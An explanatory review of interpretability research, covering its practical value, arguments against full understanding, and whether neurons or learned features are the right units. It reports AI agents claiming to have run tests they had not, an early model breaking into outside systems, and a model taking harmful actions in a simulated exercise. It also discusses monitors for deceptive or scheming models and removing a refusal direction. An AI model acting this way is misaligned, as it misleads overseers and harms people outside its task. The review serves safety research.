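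Reading activations during audits doesn't solve this problem by itself, because auditors can read only the activations they think to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations, in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic found out only months later, by searching transcripts.

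### The reply from the ambitious camp

Leo Gao worries that a technique that works now may stop working on later models. This already applies to one of the pragmatists' favourite methods, reading a model's written reasoning. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues called it a fantastic way to come up with unexpected hypotheses, but a year later Lindsey was concerned that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A team that picks methods by their results on current models could easily choose others with the same problem.

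Judging research by task scores may also discourage work that takes longer to become useful. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, interpretability methods have overhead that ordinary methods don't, so only work that outperforms the ordinary methods survives, whether or not it explains anything. A reader commenting on the DeepMind post argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks people to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives more recent examples of basic findings that proved useful, including work on causal abstraction that led to better ways of steering language models.

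Nanda and colleagues want reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several. They disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but they think such work already gets more than its share because researchers enjoy it. They also think artificial general intelligence could arrive within two to five years, so they favour research that will be useful soon. Even over longer periods, they expect faster progress from research with regular feedback.

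Proponents of this approach would welcome a very complicated method if it did better on a task that matters. The task can also test whether we understand the model. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply, and it does.

### Results that would count against each side

The pragmatists will have chosen the wrong approach if methods that work well on one generation of models keep failing on the next, and nobody can predict which will fail. They will also have chosen wrongly if a method from reverse engineering clearly beats prompting, probes and steering at finding something the researchers didn't already know. The ambitious camp will have chosen the wrong approach if simple methods keep working for several generations with small repairs, while explanations of small models still don't help anyone understand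 larger ones.

Some early evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which tested individual neurons, the sort of basic unit that the ambitious camp studies, on practical tasks in open models. The neurons needed no extra training or labelled examples, and they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so developers would still have reason to keep those classifiers. The neurons also helped to show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead.

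Anthropic has added an exercise much like the one in the Mythos 5 incident to its pre-release checks. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. And because Anthropic built the exercise around a known failure, a good score is weak evidence that a model will avoid other failures. An audit that warned of the next serious incident before it happened would be much better evidence for the practical approach.

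## The case that full understanding is out of reach

Leo Gao wants a complete account of what language models do but grants that it may be impossible. Several critics think it is impossible or not worth the effort. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) rejected most of the reasons people had given for the work. Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) objected to the idea of explaining a model through its smallest parts. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written partly in response to Amodei, gave up an earlier belief that interpretability could lead to highly reliable safeguards. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

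People often run four different claims together here, and each has different consequences for how much anyone could learn:

- A large model has no description much shorter than its weights. If so, no method could produce a full explanation that is simpler than the model, whoever or whatever does the analysis.
- A shorter description exists, but people couldn't understand it. That would limit human readers, but an AI might still be able to use the description.
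- Researchers could find a description and understand it, but never show that it leaves nothing out. They could then learn a great deal about a model without being able to guarantee that it is safe.
- Other evidence about a model costs less. This says nothing about the upper limit, only about how to spend time and money.

### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather. Both have a huge number of parts that interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built something far smaller. A summary may still get the general pattern right, but it will omit the rare cases where the risks often are.

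*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an advanced AI acting in the world is plausibly "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can predict its behaviour more efficiently than by running it in the same environment. Segerie makes a related point with the example of a model that follows a recipe book. The model's behaviour depends on the book, which isn't in the network, so someone could understand every weight and still not know what the model will do.

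Lucius Bushnaq, who works on splitting up weights, replied to Segerie in a public debate in September 2023. His argument starts from language models' ability to handle text they have never seen. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has weights, could fit the training text, but it would be little more than a lookup table and do very badly on anything new. GPT-3 does well on new text, so it must have learned something simpler than its number of weights suggests.

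A standard rule, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises a model by k log n, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. Neural networks do much better on new data than this penalty would suggest. The rule assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function, which is false for networks. Take the tiny model y = abx, where a and b are weights and the right answer is y = 6x. Any pair of weights with a product of 6 works, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. These pairs form a curve, so the model is only as complex as one with a single weight. Moving along the curve changes the weights but not the function, and Bushnaq thinks that trained networks have a great many directions like this. Some of the remaining complexity will be stored facts, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother, but researchers could describe that part as a database without explaining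 every entry.

Segerie called this probably one of the best arguments that interpretability is feasible, but noted that people might not be able to understand even a short description. The description might not be very short either, since one a thousand times shorter than GPT-3's weights would still contain 175 million numbers.

On the other hand, requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is too strict. Nobody could explain an operating system that briefly, yet engineers understand one by studying it a function at a time. Bushnaq expects that researchers can divide networks up in a similar way, once they stop doing the equivalent of asking which transistor belongs to the web browser. Nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

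### Explanations too long to follow

In one well-known study, researchers worked out the circuit that the smallest GPT-2 model uses to choose "Mary" over "John" to complete a sentence. Segerie estimates that explaining the circuit and the method would take a three-hour video. Even then, the viewer would know only why the model prefers one name to the other, not why it was considering those two names. If this is an easy case, understanding a full account of a modern model may take far more time and memory than any person has. Segerie also repeats an older worry that an AI may think in concepts that have no human equivalent.

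But people can learn concepts they didn't start with, such as the fast Fourier transform, which someone had to invent. Bushnaq expects researchers to find unfamiliar algorithms in language models and to understand them well enough to write a decent language program by hand instead of training one. In 2023, though, Bushnaq could name only one case in which researchers had probably got a mechanism right, the small network that does modular addition.

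Most readers don't need the whole description. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, uses the example of a GP who has to decide whether to trust an AI's prediction. The proposed system would trace which features and pathways led to the prediction and translate them into medical terms. By this standard, a good explanation lets the doctor notice when the model has made a mistake. This is much more achievable than a full description, but it depends on the translation being right.

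### Human labels for a model's concepts

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that researchers may bring their own concepts to a model and then mistake them for the model's. They call this an "inscription error", a term from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. In the attribution graph for Dallas and Austin, for example, researchers grouped features by hand and labelled the group "Texas". Other people might have chosen different features for the group.

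Interventions give some evidence that the researchers' grouping of features reflects how the model works. Replacing the "Texas" features with the "California" ones changed the model's answer to Sacramento, which would be surprising if the researchers had only imagined the grouping. But this shows only that the group works like "Texas" on that prompt, and it may do other things on other prompts.

The same problem comes up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Nanda and the more sceptical Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. They discuss a neuron that is active on French text. There are several such neurons and they can't all be doing the same job, so each probably does something more specific than the obvious label, "French", captures. Researchers can estimate how much the label misses, and so partly test the mismatch between human and model concepts, by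 running the model on the activations that the label predicts, as Gao describes.

The interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful that models learn concepts people can recognise. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by Eric Ho, reports that researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Ho also cites evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. The helix is the better reply to Pafla and colleagues, because few people would have thought of addition that way. The tree of life is a weaker reply because biologists already had the concept, and decoding it from Evo 2's activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

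Pafla and colleagues also doubt that a correct account of a model's internals would help the people who use it. They imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace and a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) add 1 point each, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points see a specialist the same day. A nurse can see that a raised troponin result would take someone over 65 with an abnormal trace from 1.5 points to 2.5. A chatbot can offer reasons in the same medical language, but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

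This is a good argument against giving users a feature graph as an explanation. It is much weaker when applied to auditors, who can change a model's activations and see what happens. Pafla and colleagues accept that such methods can be valuable for auditing and debugging.

### Why a list of features can't rule out a danger

Enumerative safety is the hope that researchers could show a model to be safe by listing all its features and finding none that look dangerous. Segerie considers this hope doomed.

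One reason is that features aren't good or bad in themselves. A feature that responds to guns could help a model use a gun or just recognise one. Bushnaq, who disagrees with Segerie about much else, doesn't expect to find a component for lying either, since a model could lie using the same parts that make it good at dealing with people.

Harmless features can also be dangerous in combination. Situational awareness, for instance, may combine features for the date, the model's location and what its users need. Removing any of these would make the model less useful. Checking combinations isn't practical, because the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet form about 450 trillion pairs, and a dangerous combination could involve many more than two features.

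A dangerous plan may not exist yet when researchers look for it. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, who compares a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to do so, but may still take the opportunity when it comes.

It is also hard to know whether the list is complete. Nanda points out that current tools miss things and that models seem to have a long tail of odd special cases. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

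Greenblatt argues for about 99%. One way to score an explanation is to put it in place of the model and see how much of the performance survives:

share explained = (L₀ − L_E) / (L₀ − L_M)

L₀ is the prediction error of a crude baseline that uses little more than word frequencies, L_M is the model's error, and L_E is the error with the explanation in its place. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the baseline has an error of 6, a weak model 2.08 and a strong model 2. An explanation of the strong model that predicted no better than the weak model would score 98%. Greenblatt roughly estimates that losing 2% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore score 95% and miss everything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-3.5 can't.

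Nanda found this compelling, but replied that larger models may gain their advantage mainly in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. At the time, the best explanation Nanda could cite of what one component does across all kinds of text was for an attention head in GPT-2. It captured 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version of the explanation captured 30% to 40%.

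Even a score of 100% might not be enough, because the explanation could be a huge program whose parts each make sense but interact in ways nobody foresaw. The sceptical side of the dialogue thinks that even very successful work would be unlikely to reduce the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would lower a 20% chance to about 2.4%, which would be valuable evidence but far from proof.

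A reader of Nanda's essay replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it, without having to prove that the remaining 0.1% was harmless. Nanda answers that something harmful could still get through in the exact values of the activations, or emerge from parts that each make sense individually, but is more worried about whether anyone could run a model this way. Current methods are far from making this possible, since even the transcoder version of an 18-layer model often predicted a different next token from the original.

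Finding a danger is much easier than ruling one out. A single input on which a model tries to take over would show that the model is dangerous, and the sceptics in the dialogue think knowledge of its internals could help researchers construct such an input.

### Cheaper evidence

Segerie also argues that other methods can probably achieve any goal of interpretability more easily. For instance, researchers could measure models' performance during training to see that they suddenly learn to copy repeated sequences. Studying the internals added only that induction heads appeared at the same time. Segerie wrote that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a GPT, it would far more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone.

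Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of its layers to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind had made them a lower priority by March 2025.

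Results since then have been more mixed. Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic explain Opus 4.6's stray replies in Russian, but tools that read activations contributed little to the Mythos 5 investigation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to starting from a model's smallest parts, but they still support studying its internals. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Nanda doesn't expect this alternative to provide guarantees either, and would be shocked if probes reached more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar situations in new generations of models.

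A method can be worth using even if it isn't the best one available. Nanda argues that tests of a model's behaviour have equally serious problems, and recommends combining several imperfect checks that fail for different reasons. Suppose a monitor that reads transcripts misses 20% of harmful actions, and so does a probe. Together they miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they both miss the same actions.

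### More time, and AI researchers

Bushnaq agreed in 2023 that interpretability had basically no practical use, but considered this normal for a new science. Quantum mechanics wasn't much use at first, but it later made lasers possible. The comparison doesn't show that interpretability will become useful too.

Goodfire gives more specific grounds for optimism. Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. Biologists have learned a lot about living things from imperfect measurements, whereas interpretability researchers can record everything that happens in a network and run as many experiments as they can afford. A reader of Nanda's essay who has a background in neuroscience doubts that these advantages will be enough, arguing that better access to the brain wouldn't remove the fundamental problems that hold neuroscience back, and that interpretability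 has the same problems.

AI could make a bigger difference than extra people. Nanda is pessimistic about human research but doesn't feel able to predict what thousands of AI experts could do. They might, for example, inspect every feature of a sparse autoencoder in detail. This would help most if the explanations are too long for people, and much less if no short explanation exists. People would still need a reason to trust what the AI reported.

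*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that AI is likely to make safety-relevant progress on interpretability, provided software can check the results. Even then, the results may be useful only for safety problems with a well-specified goal. Automatic checks can also mislead, as reconstruction scores sometimes did for natural language autoencoders. According to the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, AI agents sometimes claimed to have tested the effect of removing parts of a model when their code showed they hadn't. Researchers therefore need to automate the evaluation of such work too, but they don't yet have good ways to check the automated evaluators.

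Bushnaq and Segerie discussed a version of this problem in their debate. Segerie suggested using AI to help write an understandable replacement for GPT-4 from scratch. Bushnaq objected that an AI able to do that would be smarter than people and would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. Segerie replied that the same was true of an AI able to reverse-engineer GPT-4.

Evidence can inform several of these disagreements, although how much to invest in a science that may never be finished is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers can test whether neurons, learned features or larger structures are the best units of analysis by measuring how much of a model's behaviour each accounts for. They can compare methods on many tasks to see whether any one of them does well throughout. They can also measure how much information a model's activations hold and how much of it each method recovers.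 Mathematicians can prove that certain explanations are impossible to find efficiently, or that several explanations fit equally well, but such proofs matter in practice only if their assumptions hold for real models.

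## Are neurons, learned features or larger structures the right units?

Every explanation of a model's internals has to divide them into units. The attribution graph for Dallas and Austin uses learned features, the circuit for closing quotation marks uses neurons, and the label "Texas" covers several features that researchers grouped by hand. A poor choice of units can make a simple computation look complicated.

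Neurons are already in the model, so researchers don't have to train a second network to find them. Even so, most researchers had moved on to learned features by 2023. Nick Cammarata's long essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reopened the question in October 2026. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*. Goodfire and Anthropic each published a larger study of neurons that November.

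### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early results from studying individual neurons were encouraging. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers manually examined neurons in recurrent networks (an older type of language model) and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common. *Zoom In* describes one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. Learned features from the same model scored much higher. OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous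 measure.

Superposition, in which a model packs unrelated concepts together because it has too few neurons, is one possible reason for this. If it is the reason, studying neurons one at a time won't work, and researchers have to separate the concepts first. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several things for other reasons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, which lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The features are perpendicular, so the layer can represent both without interference, yet the first neuron responds equally to each. Neurons that respond to several things were therefore weaker evidence for superposition than many people thought.

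### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata now thinks the best-known examples in *Zoom In* were mistakes. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the other example, a car signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later layers could supposedly recover it. Cammarata reports that nothing in the later layers uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

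The essay attributes much of the remaining difficulty to the old design of InceptionV1, the image network in *Zoom In*. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories; for example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises a related test in which Cammarata forced layers down to very few neurons, and they seemed to stay interpretable. These are the most persuasive results in the essay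 because the two explanations predicted different outcomes. But they come from image classifiers, and a language model handles a far wider range of concepts.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. In most current models, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The SiLU function stays close to zero for very negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first number works as a gate. The second number can have either sign, so the activation a can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats these two "poles" of a neuron separately. About 90% of poles seemed to have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

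Cammarata thinks that a neuron starts by detecting something narrow and expands to related things, which the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily take it for an arbitrary mixture. Some apparent extra functions are also artefacts of the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the software looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

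The 90% figure is hard to test because a researcher with enough imagination could link almost any two inputs by a chain of small steps. Cammarata says the figure depends on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as one thing, and asks readers to treat it as a rough guide. Watching neurons during training gives better evidence, because their jobs might appear in an order that contradicts the researcher's explanation.

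According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because plausible labels for 90% of neurons would still leave almost everything about how they work together unexplained.

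Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the question, which is a good reason to want outside checks. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with the company about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### What Goodfire measured in Qwen3.6

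Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers each consist of many small networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and one shared expert runs on every token.

For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer) and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2, for example, a 2.9% rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

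That is a small drop for removing so many activations. But the weakest activations also add the least to the stream, so removing them should do less harm than removing the same number at random. A small rise in loss can also hide a real loss of ability, as Greenblatt argued about explanations of GPT-4. The result also concerns only how many neurons matter for a token. A neuron could be strongly active on very few tokens and still respond to unrelated things.

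So Tigges and colleagues also looked at what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations into modes by function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

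AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A model that had only the description judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text. This is an easy comparison. Random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado, so a vague label such as "places in the American West" would probably do almost as well as an exact one. Passages about Utah would be harder.
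- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Suppose removing the neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement would undo 8 of them. A simulation that undid 5.8 units would score 73%, although 42% of the total damage would remain.
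- **Writing new text.** From the description, a model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague description probably wouldn't be enough for this. But a description that left out one of the neuron's modes could still pass, because any one mode will do.

Simulation is the most informative of these tests because it measures how much an error worsens the model's performance. However, the 73% figure comes from replacing one neuron at a time. Replacing thousands at once would let the errors build up, as they did when Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer with a transcoder.

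### More neurons in bigger models

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, measuring how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In dense models, which have no experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, for example from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose, because larger models have so many more neurons.

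| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The 7.8% for Goodfire's model also leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If researchers instead rank all the neurons together and remove the weakest, it needs 12%.

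Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. If it sends one kind of token to an expert, the neurons there will look selective just because they rarely receive any other kind. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

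Most neurons could still have one main job, since a model could use 286,000 neurons for a token and each could be easy to label. But no person could follow that many, so Cammarata's more ambitious hope of understanding a whole network seems harder to achieve.

Explaining one behaviour may require relatively few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Unlike an attribution graph, a graph of neurons needs no error terms, because the neurons are the model's own parts.

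### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most studies label a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at the fixed list of output weights that the neuron adds to the residual stream. They interpret this list with the Jacobian lens, which identifies the words that a direction in the residual stream makes more likely.

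One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel, which tradition attributes to John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to say "John". Judged only by its inputs, it is a good example of a polysemantic neuron. An automated description of what activates it didn't mention John.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, since they never add both at once. The lens also detects only concepts that have their own token, so it could miss a second contribution that no single word expresses. Even a single word can refer to unrelated things. An auditor who removed the "John" neuron to make the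 model forget the Gospel's author might also damage what it knows about password cracking.

Another objection to using neurons as units was that the meaning of a direction seems to change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving a neuron's output to other layers and found that the output kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

They also found that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This could also help explain how a model can know more facts than it has neurons, since a hundred neurons can form about 75 million different groups of five. So even if neurons are the right units for describing what an MLP layer writes, the right unit for a fact is probably a group of them.

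### The trouble with learned features

Learned features still have some advantages. Researchers used them to make most of the discoveries in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the addition feature that was active on a citation. Features can also be learned from the residual stream, which has no neurons.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks this difference could explain much of the disagreement. The residual stream has to carry everything that later layers need in far fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so it is under much more pressure to overlap features. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. As evidence, Linsefors cites Bushnaq and colleagues, who split up the weights of a language model and found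 fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons. That model had only 67 million weights, so the result may not hold for large ones. If Linsefors is right, researchers could use neurons as the units for MLP layers and learned features for the residual stream.

But learned features have problems too. One is how much they leave out. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder at a single layer of a language model made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This was easy to miss in papers because they tended to report the loss on an ordinary scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, though it is a far bigger setback. Leo Gao basically agreed. These figures are for the autoencoders of 2024, but the transcoder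 for Haiku still had an error of more than 20% in 2025.

Learned features also change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and varied only the random starting weights. When an autoencoder with about 131,000 features was trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The rest may still be useful, but it is hard to argue that they are the units the model uses when a different random seed would have produced different ones.

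The number of features also affects what they mean. A larger autoencoder tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, and the method doesn't determine where to stop. Cammarata saw something similar in larger image networks, which had a neuron for each kind of car. But training determined the level of detail in those networks, whereas the researcher sets it for an autoencoder.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with S and a perpendicular one for the word "short", both of length 1 and both present with strength 1 whenever "short" appears. An autoencoder with a feature for each would incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ on that word. A single feature that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the blend, and the feature for words that start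 with S does not activate on "short". Because that feature still works on most words, the exception is easy to miss. A monitor that relied on a feature for deception could miss a common kind of deception in the same way, if that kind had a feature of its own.

Neurons avoid the first two problems because nobody has to fit them. Retraining the whole model would presumably give different neurons too, but lighter retraining keeps the same ones. In work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap could therefore compare each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original, and use the differences to find behaviours that training had hidden in the modified model. However, if a neuron's description is too simple, there can be exceptions that it doesn't mention, as with an absorbed feature.

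Cammarata also found that sparse autoencoders mostly learned copies of existing neurons, according to Africa's summary. If that is typical of MLP layers, autoencoders add little there.

### Rings, and directions that change meaning

Some concepts don't fit a single neuron or a single direction. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. With Monday at angle 0 and the days 51.4 degrees apart, the position of a day k steps after Monday is

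(cos 51.4k°, sin 51.4k°)

A model can represent the days of the week as points on a ring and find the day three days after Friday by moving three steps around it. Neither coordinate of a point means anything by itself. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a researcher who studied it alone would find a unit that seems to mix two unrelated days. An autoencoder could give each day its own feature, but the list of features wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. Engels and colleagues changed positions on the ring and found that the models used it for this kind of arithmetic. The helix for numbers that Ho cites is another case where the natural unit has several dimensions.

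Even if every concept is a direction, there may be no single correct list of concepts. A model could represent Saturn as the sum of "planet", "large" and "has rings", and later layers could read either "planet" or the whole combination. A list with both "Saturn" and "planet" would count part of the activation twice, but a list with only one would leave out something the model uses.

Researchers can handle rings fairly easily by looking for planes instead of lines. The results in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) are harder to accommodate. Hewitt trained a single direction that made a model do four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found two directions that each produced one task but, when added together, produced an unrelated third. These results conflict with the usual assumptions in work on features, which are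 that adding more of a direction gives more of the same concept and that adding two directions gives both concepts.

The later layers can treat one of these directions at twice the strength as something entirely different. Hewitt searched for the directions deliberately, so they don't show that models store their ordinary concepts this way, but a researcher who labels a feature at one strength should still check the label at others. The same check applies to neurons, and Tigges and colleagues find that their neuron descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations.

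### An experiment that could settle it

Part of the dispute is about why some neurons respond to several things, and researchers could test that by training the same model several times from different random starting points. If models assign concepts to neurons arbitrarily, the pairings should differ from run to run, with cars sharing a neuron with cats in one and with teacups in another. If neurons start with one concept and gradually come to respond to similar ones, the pairings should mostly be related in every run, and training records should show the second response developing from the first. People who don't know which pairs are real would have to judge whether they are related, so that researchers don't imagine connections. inneratom-ai's planned labelling study of the 90% claim will need a similar rule for deciding when a neuron has only one job.

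The practical question of which units give the best explanations needs a different experiment. Researchers could divide one MLP layer of a large open model in five ways: into neurons, transcoder features, pieces of the weights, groups of neurons and, as a control, random directions. An AI would describe each set of units using the same texts and the same total number of words. The researchers would then predict the activations of all the units at once from the descriptions alone, run the model with those predictions on new text, and express the resulting loss in performance as an amount of compute. This combines the two measures Gao supported in a 2024 reply to Bushnaq, which were performance in terms of compute and how well an explanation predicts when a unit is active.

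The new text should include near misses, such as Utah for the Colorado neuron, and enough rare cases to expose gaps like the one at "short". If neurons did best, researchers could stop training dictionaries for MLP layers. If groups of neurons did much better than single neurons for the same number of words, that would favour larger units. If random directions did nearly as well as everything else, the descriptions would capture little about the model, whichever units researchers chose.

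## Does any one method do best across tasks?

Researchers have compared methods directly on several tasks, and the best method has varied by task and has often been a simple one. A method that recovered the units a model really uses should help with almost any task, from detecting a concept to finding one that nobody knew to look for.

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders more than any other candidate. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data in which they knew every true feature. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. But imperfect features might still be useful, and only practical tests can show whether they are.

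### Detecting a known concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and trained classifiers on the activations at the last token. Some classifiers used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied five standard methods to the raw activations, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe).

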